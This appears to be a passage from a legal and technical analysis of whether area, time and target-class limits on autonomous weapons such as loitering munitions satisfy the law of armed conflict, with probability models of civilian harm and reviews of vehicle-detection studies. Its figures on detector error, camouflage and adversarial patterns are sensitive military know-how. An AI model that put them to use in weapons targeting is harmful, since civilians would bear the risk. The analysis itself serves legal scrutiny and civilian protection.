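A blind interval does not make artillery unlawful, and defenders of limits can point out that many cruise missiles fly blind for much longer. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At 500 miles an hour, it would take four hours to fly that far, eight times the loitering munition's half-hour.

But the interval is only one thing to compare. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes fire-and-forget munitions as homing in on specific targets or aim points that human operators selected (CNAS, 2021).

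| Weapon | Who chose the aim point | Time from last human decision to strike | What the user does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | The attackers, as coordinates | About a minute at long range | Who has just moved into or out of that spot |
| Cruise missile against a building | The planners, as coordinates | Up to about four hours | Who is in or near the building on arrival |
| Fire-and-forget missile | The pilot, by picking a target | Usually seconds or minutes | What the target does next and who comes close to it |
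| Loitering munition in the 20-square-kilometre box | Nobody; the munition finds a match | Up to 30 minutes | Which vehicle it will hit, where, when, and who will be nearby |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Nobody; a missile triggers it | As long as the crew leaves it on | Which missile it will hit, from which direction and when |

The last column matters a lot, as a rough count shows. If the loitering munition's box is divided into squares 100 metres across and its half-hour into minutes, it could strike in any of 2,000 squares during any of 30 minutes. That makes 60,000 combinations of place and time, compared with one for the gunner. A gunner who sees a school beside one tank can aim at another tank, but the user of the munition can protect the school only by redrawing the box or shortening the time window.

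A ship's gun also has a great many combinations, so their number alone is not decisive. The comparison with artillery works fairly well in empty places but badly in mixed ones. If the box is bare desert containing only an enemy tank column on its way to fight, the user can answer the legal question for all 60,000 cases from that one fact. If it contains farms, a road and a village, the user needs many separate facts, some of which will change within the half-hour.

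Anti-tank mines are a better precedent for the view that limits suffice, and the United States uses them as one, but they too combine limits with control over the surroundings. A commander who expects a tank attack may lawfully lay mines across a mountain pass without choosing a particular tank or knowing when one will set off a mine, which may be weeks later. States adopted special rules for mines, however, including fencing and monitoring.

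### Ensure, or reasonably expect?

Much of the disagreement is about how sure the user must be. The ICRC writes that users must "ensure" that every possible strike complies with the law. Schmitt and Thurnher's test is whether the commander's decision was reasonable. Yet the ICRC also tells users to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes, and at one point asks only that they be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. On wording alone, this standard is hardly stricter than Boothby's "acceptable assurance".

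The two sides differ over events that a user can foresee but considers unlikely, such as a 1 in 100 chance that fleeing civilians are driving an abandoned troop carrier. Both sides would expect the user to act on that possibility if it had happened twice in the same district the week before, and neither would blame the user if nobody had any reason to imagine it.

A strict reading of "reasonably foreseeable" covers this event, so the strike on the carrier is a possible strike that the user must rule out by watching the road, changing the limits or not launching the munition. A looser reading covers only what a reasonable commander would let affect the decision. Schmitt and Thurnher allow that commander to consider the military value of the target, the safety of friendly forces and whether another chance to attack is likely. On that reading, the same 1 in 100 risk might be acceptable in the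 middle of a major battle but not in a quiet sector.

Both readings have problems. The strict one would rule out attacks on any crewed vehicle, so the ICRC must be setting aside some foreseeable events, such as a surrender, as too unlikely. The dispute is then over how unlikely an event must be before it can be set aside.

The loose reading is harder to defend when there are many launches. If each launch has an independent 1 in 100 chance of hitting protected people, the chance that at least one of 200 launches does so is about 87 per cent. Every commander may have acted reasonably, even though their headquarters could expect at least one launch to hit protected people. The same is true of artillery, but weapons that need little human attention make large numbers of launches easier.

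The American paper of 2019 and the ICRC also differ on what the user should assess. The paper refers to the risk from activating the weapon, while the ICRC looks at each strike that might follow. In the earlier example, the box contains 19 square kilometres of empty fields and one of crowded village. If a strike in the village would kill 20 civilians, a strike elsewhere would kill none, and the tank is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, the average is one civilian death per activation. A commander might not consider that excessive, but might well find the village strike unlawful if it has to be assessed separately.

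In practice, the duty to take precautions will often lead both approaches to the same result. Excluding the village from the geofence would usually have little effect on the attack, and the United States also requires further feasible precautions. The results differ when excluding the village would ruin the attack, for example because the only road the tanks can use runs through it.

The treaty's wording supports Schmitt and Thurnher's view that the law does not require certainty. Proportionality depends on harm that "may be expected" and Article 57 on what is "feasible", and neither term means a guarantee. The wording gives less support to averaging harm across strikes. Article 51 forbids any single attack with excessive expected harm, so if each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC proposes, a safe strike in the fields cannot offset one with excessive expected harm in the village.

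Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, determining the target's legal status and identifying the individual target. He argues that nobody can complete this duty at activation, because it concerns the actual object attacked. If he is right, something must finish verifying the target after launch, and a geofence and a timer cannot. For a Phalanx, the only remaining question is whether a radar track is an incoming missile. For a weapon that attacks troop carriers, the remaining questions include who is inside. His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to relying on limits alone in harder cases like the troop carrier than in easy ones like the Phalanx.

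### What has to be true of the target and the place

Limits come closest to being enough when the target's legal status is stable. Missiles and other projectiles in flight meet this condition almost perfectly. A transmitting military radar and a warship at sea come fairly close, though both can have crews who surrender or are wounded. A troop carrier's status is less stable, and a truck that soldiers borrowed that morning does not meet the condition at all.

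The surroundings must also be empty of civilians, and the user must know that they are. Even if a valley is empty, a commander with no recent information about it meets only the first requirement. This is why Boothby relies on pattern-of-life data, and why Schmitt and Thurnher say that an attacker may have to send a reconnaissance drone first if one is available and would help identify the target.

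Finally, the interval must be short relative to how quickly the facts can change. Even Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the longer it is since a person last set the weapon's parameters, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes, because patterns of life shift. No rule sets a maximum interval. SIPRI (2021) treated it as an open question how far in advance a user may make the assessment, how long it stays valid and whether someone must keep it up to date.

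The area the user has to check depends on both the size of the loitering munition's box and how long the munition operates there. To be sure that no civilian car averaging 40 kilometres an hour can enter the box during the half-hour, the user has to know that at the start there are no such cars inside it or within 20 kilometres of its edge, an area of about 1,600 square kilometres. With a five-minute window, the margin shrinks to about 3.3 kilometres and the area to about 115 square kilometres. These figures assume that cars can approach from every direction. If only two roads lead in, watching both may be enough.

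These figures help to explain why deserts and the high seas recur in the examples, since a user there can know a great deal about a large area from very little information. The figures also show why limits alone aren't enough for a ship's gun near a civilian air route. The gun may stay in automatic mode far longer than an airliner takes to arrive, so somebody has to keep checking the sky and be ready to switch the gun off.

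## Can a permitted target class replace the judgement that something is a military objective?

A target class is meant to let the user decide before activation that every object of a certain kind is a military objective, so that the weapon only has to recognise objects of that kind. Whether one decision can cover them all depends on what makes each object a military objective.

### What the sensors would have to detect

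Under Article 52, an object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A target class works best for objects that contribute by their nature, such as tanks, because sensors can detect much of what makes an object a tank. A contribution through location, purpose or use depends on facts that may not be visible in the object itself.

| Source of the contribution | Example | The fact that matters | What the sensors register |
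|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank | It is a fighting vehicle | Hull, gun, tracks, engine heat |
| Use | A utility truck | Soldiers are riding to the front in it | A truck |
| Purpose | A bridge | The enemy intends to cross it | A bridge |
| Location | A hill | It overlooks a road that the attackers need | A hill |

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The truck is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, and destroying it at any other time is unlikely to bring a military advantage. Fleeing civilians may also be driving similar trucks.

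A stricter profile would help only a little. If the weapon attacked only trucks heading towards the front, it would spare many families, but it could still hit a farmer driving home. Lawyers could also disagree about whether a truck driving back empty to collect more soldiers is still a military objective, and neither the profile nor a sensor reading would settle the question.

Purpose is even harder to judge, because the attacker has to work out what the enemy intends. The ICRC points out that the clues to this depend on context and can't all be listed, which makes them unsuitable for a general profile. It concludes that attackers may not classify whole groups of objects as military objectives in advance, except "to some extent" where the objects are military by nature.

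The line between nature and the other three criteria is not always sharp. A pickup truck with a heavy machine gun bolted to its bed began as a civilian object, but a good camera can detect the gun. It is more useful to ask whether the sensors can detect the fact that makes the object a target.

Sari compares two Israeli weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. The Harpy homes in on the feature that defines its target class, a hostile radar emission, and breaks off the attack if the emission stops. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, uses machine learning to model a target type's appearance, which it compares with its camera image. Its operator normally assigns it a particular target, but Sari considers a similar weapon that searches an area for, say, self-propelled guns. That weapon would use visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability would depend on how well appearance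 indicates legal status. Appearance is a good guide for tanks but a bad one for trucks. The loitering munition that looks for armoured vehicles depends on appearance in the same way.

### When a tank is not a lawful target

The ICRC is right to claim only that weapons aimed at military objectives by nature carry a lower risk of hitting a protected object. Membership of the class is strong evidence that an object contributes to military action, but weaker evidence that destroying it would offer a definite advantage at that moment. The ICRC holds that an object is not a military objective if destroying it would offer no such advantage. Even apart from cases where the crew surrenders, an armoured vehicle can fall outside the legal definition or have special protection in several ways.

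Armoured ambulances are the clearest case of protected vehicles that can fall within a permitted target class. Manufacturers build the Boxer, a German-Dutch armoured vehicle, both as a troop carrier and as an ambulance, and a detector that labels either version "Boxer" is correct. A camera at the right angle in daylight might pick out a red cross on the hull, but a profile based on shape and engine heat would not include it. Article 57 requires attackers to verify that the target is a military objective and, as a separate question, that it is not "subject to special protection".

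Whether destroying an abandoned tank offers a military advantage depends largely on the tank's condition. If the crew left it because it ran out of fuel, the enemy can refuel it, so destroying it still offers an advantage. If an earlier strike burnt it out, there is usually nothing to gain from attacking it again. The two tanks may look much the same from the air once both have cooled.

A captured tank keeps its shape, so a target profile based on shape cannot detect who now holds the tank or how it is being used. If the enemy has captured the tank and is using it, it is as lawful a target as any other. If the attacker's own side has captured it, a strike may kill friendly troops. If a town has put it on display in the main square, it contributes nothing to the fighting and the people around it are civilians. Where both sides field the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72, a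 profile of that model cannot distinguish one side's tanks from the other's, even if none have been captured.

Destroying a working tank in enemy hands usually offers a military advantage, because the enemy can bring it back into the fight. One exception might be a row of tanks that the enemy has parked for handover under a local ceasefire.

A user with good information can rule out most of these cases. A user who watched an enemy tank company drive into a valley an hour ago knows that it is not a column of ambulances or a museum display. But that confidence comes from what the user knows about this particular company, and limiting the weapon to "armoured vehicles" adds little to it.

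### Doubt and the duty to verify

The presumption of civilian status in Article 52(3) covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes. It protects an ordinary truck that might be carrying soldiers, but not a tank.

A match threshold cannot apply this presumption, because a clear view of a truck raises the score for "truck" without reducing the doubt about who is using it.

The duty to verify applies to tanks as well as trucks. Sari ties this duty to the actual object attacked and gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Although they are military objectives as a class, the object in front of the sensor may be a lorry.

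He supports this reading with judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the Strugar case, on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not accept the defence's bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the appeals judges refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, but the second counts against treating a whole area as enemy territory without assessing the targets in it.

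The Danish and Norwegian manuals say that attackers must keep reassessing a target until they strike, even if the person or object is on an approved target list. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. If attackers have to recheck a building they have already identified, it would be odd if they could skip the check for members of a permitted class that they have never seen.

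The law is not settled, however. Article 51 bans attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective", and SIPRI found disagreement over whether a class of targets can satisfy that phrase. Article 57 requires attackers to do only what is feasible to verify their targets. One of the ICRC's original drafts would have obliged them to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, but states rejected this as unrealistic. A user who cannot see the eventual target has therefore not automatically breached that duty. But it will often be feasible to find out what else in the permitted area might match the target profile, and this can matter more than the quality of the detector.

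### Two kinds of error

A weapon can strike the wrong object in two ways. It may mistake a lorry for an armoured vehicle, which is an error of recognition. Or it may correctly recognise an armoured vehicle that is an ambulance, which is an error of status. Better sensors and more training data reduce errors of recognition but not errors of status, because in those cases the object does belong to the class the user specified.

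Errors of recognition depend heavily on the surroundings. Suppose that the loitering munition's profile matches 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and 1 per cent of other vehicles. These are invented figures. If the box contains a armoured vehicles and b others, the expected share of matches that are wrong is roughly:

0.01b / (0.9a + 0.01b)

Engineers call this kind of ratio the false discovery rate, which is false detections divided by all detections. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses it alongside the rate of missed targets to judge drone detection systems.

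| Armoured vehicles in the box | Other vehicles in the box | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.9 | 2 | 69% |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The target class and the detector are the same in every row, and only the surroundings differ. If a column of ten tanks leaves the box ten minutes after launch, the user's situation changes from the first row to the third, even though the user hasn't changed any settings.

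The munition can strike only once, so its user cares most about the first match. If it comes across the vehicles in random order, its strike has about a 17 per cent chance of being wrong in the first row and 61 per cent in the second. These figures are a little lower than those in the table because a half-hour with several false matches can still produce only one wrong strike.

States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway's manual requires that the object is more likely than not to be a lawful target. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. If the user has only the match to go on, the first row meets the Norwegian test, because 82 per cent of matches are correct, but the second row, at 31 per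 cent, does not. Few people would call even 82 per cent reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, and that the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. On any of these standards, a match score that justifies a strike in one box may not justify it in another.

A better detector helps mainly if it makes fewer false matches. In the second row, raising the match rate for armoured vehicles from 90 to 100 per cent would lower the wrong share only from 69 to 67 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent, the false-match rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,200. It may be easier to choose a box with fewer other vehicles in it. If the box contains no other vehicles, even a poor profile cannot mistake one for a tank. This is a good reason for the ICRC to combine its limit on targets with a demand that no civilian objects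 be present.

The detector can also correctly match a vehicle whose status means that the user may not attack it. Suppose that one of the ten armoured vehicles in the first row is an ambulance and another is a burnt-out wreck. On average, 1.8 of the nine correct matches then fall on these two vehicles, and the share of bad matches rises from 18 to 35 per cent. Even a perfect detector, which would match all ten armoured vehicles and nothing else, would make two bad matches out of ten.

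### What tests of vehicle recognition have measured

A detector's figures of 90 and 1 per cent also vary with the scenery, the weather and how the enemy hides its vehicles. Researchers have published several relevant tests since 2025, though none used a complete weapon.

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, came closest to reproducing what a munition would see. They ran publicly available detectors from eight families, trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames from 80 military videos that could not have been in the training data. The footage showed people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles such as the T-62, T-72 and BMP-1, some of them partly behind trees. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is out of 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects and falls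 as it makes false detections.

On aerial footage, the best detector scored 18.7 without further training and 27.1 after training on civilian drone images. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires the detector's outline to fit the object more closely, no detector scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a purpose-built weapon would do. Its makers would train it on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. Some scores were also low because outlines left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters for finding the tank. But the task was easier than the munition's in one important respect, because the researchers merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class. A detector that mistook a van for a tank would not have scored any lower.

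Camouflage can make even detectors trained on military vehicles less accurate. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types under branches, netting or multispectral camouflage. The average score fell from 86.6 to 56.8. It was lowest with branches, at 54.1, and was 75.4 with multispectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but mostly leaves its outline visible. Adding training images with AI-generated camouflage raised the overall score to 69.9.

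Most of these photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Confusing two kinds of tank may not matter to a user who has permitted all armoured vehicles, but it matters a great deal if the type is the only clue to which army a vehicle belongs to.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered parts of photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes. One model identified 81 per cent of the vehicles in clear pictures. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when six broad bars hid about 80 per cent of the picture, and by 60.2 points when fine streaks resembling rain hid the same amount. Artificial streaks are a crude substitute for real rain, but the gap suggests that the total area hidden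 is a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall.

In the same experiment, retraining only the final layer of another model on military images raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent, but the model then lost a larger share of its accuracy than before as artificial snow covered the picture. A buyer who tested both versions only in fine weather would see the improvement and miss the greater sensitivity to snow.

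Unfamiliar terrain is a problem for infrared cameras too. According to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), place, altitude, weather and time of day vary substantially both between and within collections of infrared drone images. This makes it hard to build a detector that works well in conditions it wasn't trained on.

An enemy can also design patterns to fool the software. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested this on uncrewed boats, using patterns that someone could print and fix to the hull. Patterns designed with full knowledge of the detector hid 6 of 33 boats from a small model and 8 of 35 from a large one. None of 420 attempts made a detector relabel a hostile boat as harmless. The samples are small, and results for boats at sea may not hold for tanks in a wood. For distinction, labelling a harmless object as hostile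 is a more worrying mistake than the reverse.

The user of the munition most needs to know its false-match rate on local traffic, but none of the three vehicle tests measured it. Liezenga and colleagues did not separate civilian from military vehicles, and the other two teams used their models to sort military vehicles into types. A user would have to measure how often the profile matches the district's tractors, lorries and buses, in the expected weather and from the expected height.

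The three tests also do not report separate results for decoys or wrecks. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes that armies have long used dummy tanks to mislead aerial reconnaissance. Attacking a dummy in an empty field wastes a munition, but attacking one beside a row of houses can also kill civilians for almost no military gain. Better recognition might one day expose most dummies. It is less likely to solve the problem of wrecks, because a wreck is a real tank and a detector that classifies it as one is correct.

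## Can area and time limits keep civilians out of danger inside the box?

The loitering munition is less likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank where there are few civilian vehicles, so its user has good reason to choose a box empty of civilians. Limits on area and time make such a box easier to find and check, but they do much less to keep civilians from entering it.

Civilians inside the box may accidentally trigger a strike or be near a real target when the weapon hits it. The ICRC notes that the danger grows with the number of civilians there.

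### What a smaller box and a shorter window achieve

A smaller box takes less time to search. A reconnaissance drone filming a strip 500 metres wide at 60 kilometres an hour would cover 30 square kilometres an hour. It would need 40 minutes to search the munition's 20-square-kilometre box, but only 10 minutes for a 5-square-kilometre one.

The search time matters because the information about the first strip gets older while the drone searches the rest. If the user launches the munition straight after the search and it strikes at the end of its 30-minute window, the information about the first strip is 70 minutes old. With the smaller box and a 15-minute window, it is 25 minutes old.

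Area and time limits give the munition no information about people. So if a family walks into the box after launch, their safety depends on what the user knew or foresaw beforehand, unless someone is still watching and can call off the strike.

The danger also extends beyond the geofence, because fragments from a strike just inside it can land outside. If they are dangerous up to 200 metres away, the user of a box of 4 by 5 kilometres has to search about 23.7 square kilometres instead of 20. For a box of 2 by 2.5 kilometres, the area grows from 5 square kilometres to about 6.9, a much larger proportional increase. Indirect effects, such as those of damage to critical infrastructure, can reach further, and the ICRC counts them as expected civilian harm at any distance if the attacker could reasonably foresee them.

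### A model of civilians entering the box

A simple model shows how much the limits help. Suppose that the box is empty at launch and that civilians then enter at an average rate of r per square kilometre per hour. If they arrive independently and the rate is steady, the chance that at least one enters during the window is:

P = 1 − exp(−r × area × time)

The expected number of arrivals is r × area × time, and the chance that nobody arrives is exp(−r × area × time). For a quiet day, the table uses an invented rate of 0.02, or one arrival every two and a half hours in the larger box. For an evacuation nearby, it uses an assumed rate ten times as high.

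| Area | Window | Chance that someone enters on a quiet day | Chance during an evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 square km | 2 hours | 55% | Over 99% |
| 20 square km | 30 minutes | 18% | 86% |
| 5 square km | 15 minutes | 2.5% | 22% |

The first row uses the search area and flight time of an imaginary anti-tank munition from a scenario exercise in SIPRI (2024). The second row is for the munition in the running example.

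On a quiet day, the tighter limits cut the chance from 18 to 2.5 per cent. The evacuation raises the chance in the smaller box to 22 per cent, which more than cancels this gain. The user can set the area and the time but has little control over r, which can jump when shells hit a nearby town or a rumour of a ceasefire spreads. The user's own attack may also raise r, since people run from explosions.

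The model's rough assumptions overstate some risks and understate others. For example, people often travel together. If the same number of civilians arrived in cars of four, the chance of anyone entering the larger box on a quiet day would fall from 18 to about 5 per cent, but each arrival would put four people at risk.

The formula also assumes that arrivals are proportional to area, but people enter a box across its edge. The smaller box has a quarter of the larger box's area but half its perimeter. If arrivals are proportional to perimeter, the chance in the last row is about 5 per cent on a quiet day, twice the figure in the table.

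The most doubtful assumption is that the box is empty at launch. Even if the drone detects everyone present, people can enter a strip after it has passed. Counting them raises the figure from 18 per cent to about 28 per cent.

But a civilian inside the box is harmed only if a strike lands close enough. Suppose a strike injures anyone within 100 metres. A single civilian at a random spot in the larger box then has about a 1 in 640 chance of being injured. In the smaller box the chance is about 1 in 160, because the strike affects a larger share of the area.

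A smaller box therefore makes it less likely that anyone enters, but more likely that a person who has entered is close to the strike. In this model the two effects cancel out, so the expected number of people within 100 metres of a single strike does not depend on the area. It is about 0.03 × r × t, where t is the number of hours since launch. Shortening the window reduces the danger to bystanders, but shrinking the area does so only if the user picks emptier ground or learns more about it.

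Civilians and tanks both use roads, so their positions are not random. If a tank and a civilian are both somewhere on the same five-kilometre stretch of road, the chance that they are within 100 metres of each other is about 4 per cent, some 25 times higher than if they were scattered at random. A civilian whose van matches the target profile is in danger even with no tank nearby, because the weapon would attack the van itself.

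### Fences, exclusion zones and kill boxes

An attacker can also try to lower r by keeping people out. Armed forces already use barriers, warning signs and exclusion zones around autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC. It thinks users can manage the risks more easily on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, or in places where they can "effectively and legitimately" exclude civilians, such as a fenced military compound or an air exclusion zone.

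A fence physically stops people if someone maintains and guards it, whereas an exclusion zone is an announcement that reduces arrivals only if people hear about it, can stay away and choose to.

At sea, even the legal basis for exclusion zones is unsettled. *Exclusion Zones in the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea* (International Law Studies, vol. 92) attributes much of the controversy to inconsistent state practice and to the freedom of the high seas, which every state's ships enjoy. Some states have defended their zones as reprisals against an enemy's violations, which is a weak basis for a general rule.

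Declaring a zone does not change the status of the ships inside it, so a merchant ship that strays in is still a merchant ship. Under IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), an expert restatement that dates from 1994, the same law applies inside a zone as outside. The manual also rules out hostile actions by the warring parties in neutral waters, so a geofence at sea has to exclude those waters. Announcing a zone may make merchant ships less likely to be there, which is useful evidence for an attacker, but the attacker still has to check.

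The purpose of a "kill box" is to coordinate attacks, not to mark a cleared area. US forces have used kill boxes since the 1991 Gulf War, when aircraft attacked Iraqi ground forces and mobile targets inside them (ALSA, 2008). A draft manual by ALSA, a US military centre that writes shared procedures for the services, treats the kill box as a measure for coordinating fire support. It quotes the official definition, which begins "a three-dimensional area reference" and refers to coordination, control and rapid attacks. The current US manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution.

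Nothing in that definition concerns civilians. A pilot who knows that a kill box is active knows something about how friendly forces have arranged their attacks, but not whether the villages inside it are empty. A headquarters that copied its kill boxes into an autonomous weapon as geofences would be using boundaries its staff drew to coordinate friendly forces.

### Evacuations and the people who stay

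Evacuation is the main way to empty a populated area, and it is often incomplete. Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian city on the front line in the Donetsk region, still had 1,300 civilian residents in June 2026 despite constant Russian fire, according to *Under Fire from Everything* (Chyrenko, 2026). Civilians were still there at the end of August, when a soldier told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal why it was hard to get them out (*Blocking the Evacuation*).

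Russian state media assign blame differently but also describe civilians under fire. In November, *Lie Down and Don't Move* (Balakirev, 2026) reported an interview with a woman who had left the city. She said people got out in small groups, and when something appeared in the air, their guides told them to drop to the ground and keep completely still. She blamed Ukrainian drones. Her account comes from one side's broadcaster, but the Ukrainian reports also describe civilians in the city months into the fighting for it.

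These reports show why a box over an evacuated city could not be presumed empty, although none of them concerns an autonomous weapon. If 1,300 people were spread evenly over 65 square kilometres, a box of 20 square kilometres would contain 400 of them and a box of 5 square kilometres would contain 100. The time limit would not change these numbers, because the people would be there from the start.

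People who shelter indoors or lie still when they hear a drone are also hard to count, so one search that finds nobody is weak evidence that a box is empty when there was good reason to expect people in it. Suppose a user expects an average of five civilians in the box, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution, and a drone has an 80 per cent chance of spotting each one. If the drone sees nobody, there is still about a 63 per cent chance that at least one person is there.

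An incomplete evacuation can also leave far more people behind. In October 2023 Israel told the population of northern Gaza, which the United Nations put at about 1.1 million, to move south. Hundreds of thousands were still in the north weeks later.

Staying at home after an evacuation order is not taking a direct part in hostilities, so civilians who remain keep their legal protection, whether they are too ill to travel, have nowhere to go or refuse to leave. The same is true of those who return to feed animals or look for a relative. An attacker who has given a warning may reasonably expect fewer civilians, but must base the estimate on how many people seem to have left, not how many received the order.

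The law also limits the power to order people out. In occupied territory, Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) allows an occupying power to evacuate an area only if the security of the population or imperative military reasons demand it. The occupier must also return people to their homes once the fighting there has ended. The convenience of having an empty box for an autonomous weapon seems unlikely to justify an evacuation by itself.

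### Should the law require that no civilians be present?

Critics can fairly object that the ICRC goes beyond existing law when it demands that no civilians or civilian objects be present, because the law allows civilian harm that is not excessive.

The ICRC responds that existing law "does not hold all the answers" and that states have often restricted weapons beyond what the general rules require. It cites the special restrictions on booby traps in populated areas and on incendiary weapons within a "concentration of civilians". These are good precedents for keeping a weapon out of towns, but weaker ones for banning it wherever one farmer might be at work. The ICRC's milder 2024 proposal, which referred only to concentrations of civilians, would be easier to defend with these precedents.

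A stronger argument for requiring the complete absence of civilians is that it simplifies what the user must judge before launch. With civilians in the box, the user has to estimate how many might be near each possible target at each possible moment, and weigh the expected harm against the value of destroying a vehicle that nobody has yet identified. If there are no civilians or civilian objects within reach of any strike, and no indirect harm further away, the expected civilian harm is zero, which cannot be excessive however small the military advantage. The user then has to answer only one factual question, whether the area is empty and will stay so.

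This simplifies the problem, but it does not protect a tank crew that is trying to surrender. The user also still has to forecast whether anyone will enter the box. Even for the small box on a quiet day, the chance in the model is 2.5 per cent. No commander could guarantee that no civilians will be present on land without a barrier, so the rule would need a standard such as reasonable certainty, and states would have to agree on what that means.

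The participants in SIPRI's exercise, mostly IHL lawyers, came close to agreeing on that standard. All apparently accepted that users should be reasonably certain that the surroundings will not change materially after activation. Most would let the imaginary anti-tank munition operate for two hours without contact with its user if the area was free of civilians. If the presence of civilians "could not be ruled out", everyone wanted much stricter controls.

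They disagreed on whether to ban such use altogether. Many who favoured a ban would accept an autonomous weapon among civilians only if a person supervised it in real time and could intervene, although the exercise's definition of an autonomous weapon excluded weapons used that way. Some conceded that a lawful use might exist in theory, but thought the general risk of excessive harm outweighed such narrow cases. Opponents of a ban preferred tighter limits on area and duration, or would allow the use against targets of high military value, which can justify more civilian harm under existing law.

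A short time window can reduce the danger to civilians who might arrive later, as the model shows, but it cannot help those already in a cellar beside the road when the munition takes off. Even if the target has high military value, the user still has to know roughly how many people are in the cellar before deciding whether the target is worth the harm.

The United States has argued that requiring that no civilians be present could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". SIPRI gives the example of defending a populated area, where a more accurate autonomous weapon with a smaller warhead might endanger civilians less than the alternatives. The ICRC rejects the general claim that autonomy makes attacks more precise. It argues that users of autonomous weapons know less about the eventual target, and that armed forces can use the same precision technology in weapons whose targets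 a person chooses.

Each side is right about a different kind of weapon. When a rocket is heading for a town, a person may not have time to choose the target, and a ban on automatic interceptors wherever civilians are present would leave those civilians exposed. That argument is weaker for a munition that searches a town for tanks, because the attacker can often wait until someone has found a tank and looked at what is around it. An exception for weapons that fire only at incoming projectiles would answer much of the American objection, as long as the interceptor itself did not put too many bystanders at risk.

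The reference to civilian objects needs narrowing too. Farmhouses, barns and power lines are usually civilian objects, so a literal reading would exclude most farmland even after every resident had left, and would leave little except open sea, desert and fenced military sites. Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly those places, so the ICRC may see this as an advantage. But a rule covering only the objects a strike could realistically hit or damage would protect civilians almost as well and be easier for states to accept.

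Civilians' safety would also depend heavily on what counted as proof that they had left. If an evacuation order were enough, armed forces would have an incentive to issue orders and then treat everyone who stayed as if they had gone. A rule requiring recent evidence of who was still there would avoid this. Under such a rule, an army that had read the June reports could not have treated Kostiantynivka as empty.

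## Can a weapon inside its limits recognise surrender and wounds?

An area with no civilians can still contain enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking them.

### What counts as surrender

A soldier must signal surrender through some action. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, soldiers on land usually lay down their weapons and raise both hands, or cease fire, wave a white flag and come out of shelter with their hands up. A soldier caught by surprise may raise their arms while still carrying a weapon. Retreating is not enough, because retreating troops can regroup and attack again.

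The US military law teachers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte write in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023) that an offer of surrender must be genuine and unambiguous, and must come when the enemy can feasibly accept it. In the 1991 Gulf War, US tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. According to an American report on the incident, the issue was one of reasonableness, and someone who fights until the last possible moment runs the risk that the attackers will not see the gesture of surrender or cannot stop in time.

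Even the white flag, the best-known signal of surrender, is ambiguous. The ICRC lists Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic among the states that treat it as surrender, and Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States among those that treat it as a request to negotiate. The British manual says that the flag legally means only a request to communicate, but that in practice individual soldiers and small parties use it to surrender. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and Argentine fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept the surrender. One explanation is that only one group of Argentines was surrendering and another had not seen the flag.

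Soldiers too badly hurt to defend themselves do not have to signal anything to be protected from attack. A soldier with a leg wound who keeps firing a machine gun is still a lawful target, but one who has passed out behind the same gun is not.

Article 40 adds a ban on denying quarter, which means refusing to spare enemies who surrender or can no longer fight. It forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Crane (2026), the founding chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, stresses in *Raising the Black Flag* that the order to kill surrendering soldiers is itself a crime.

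### Why tighter limits miss the change

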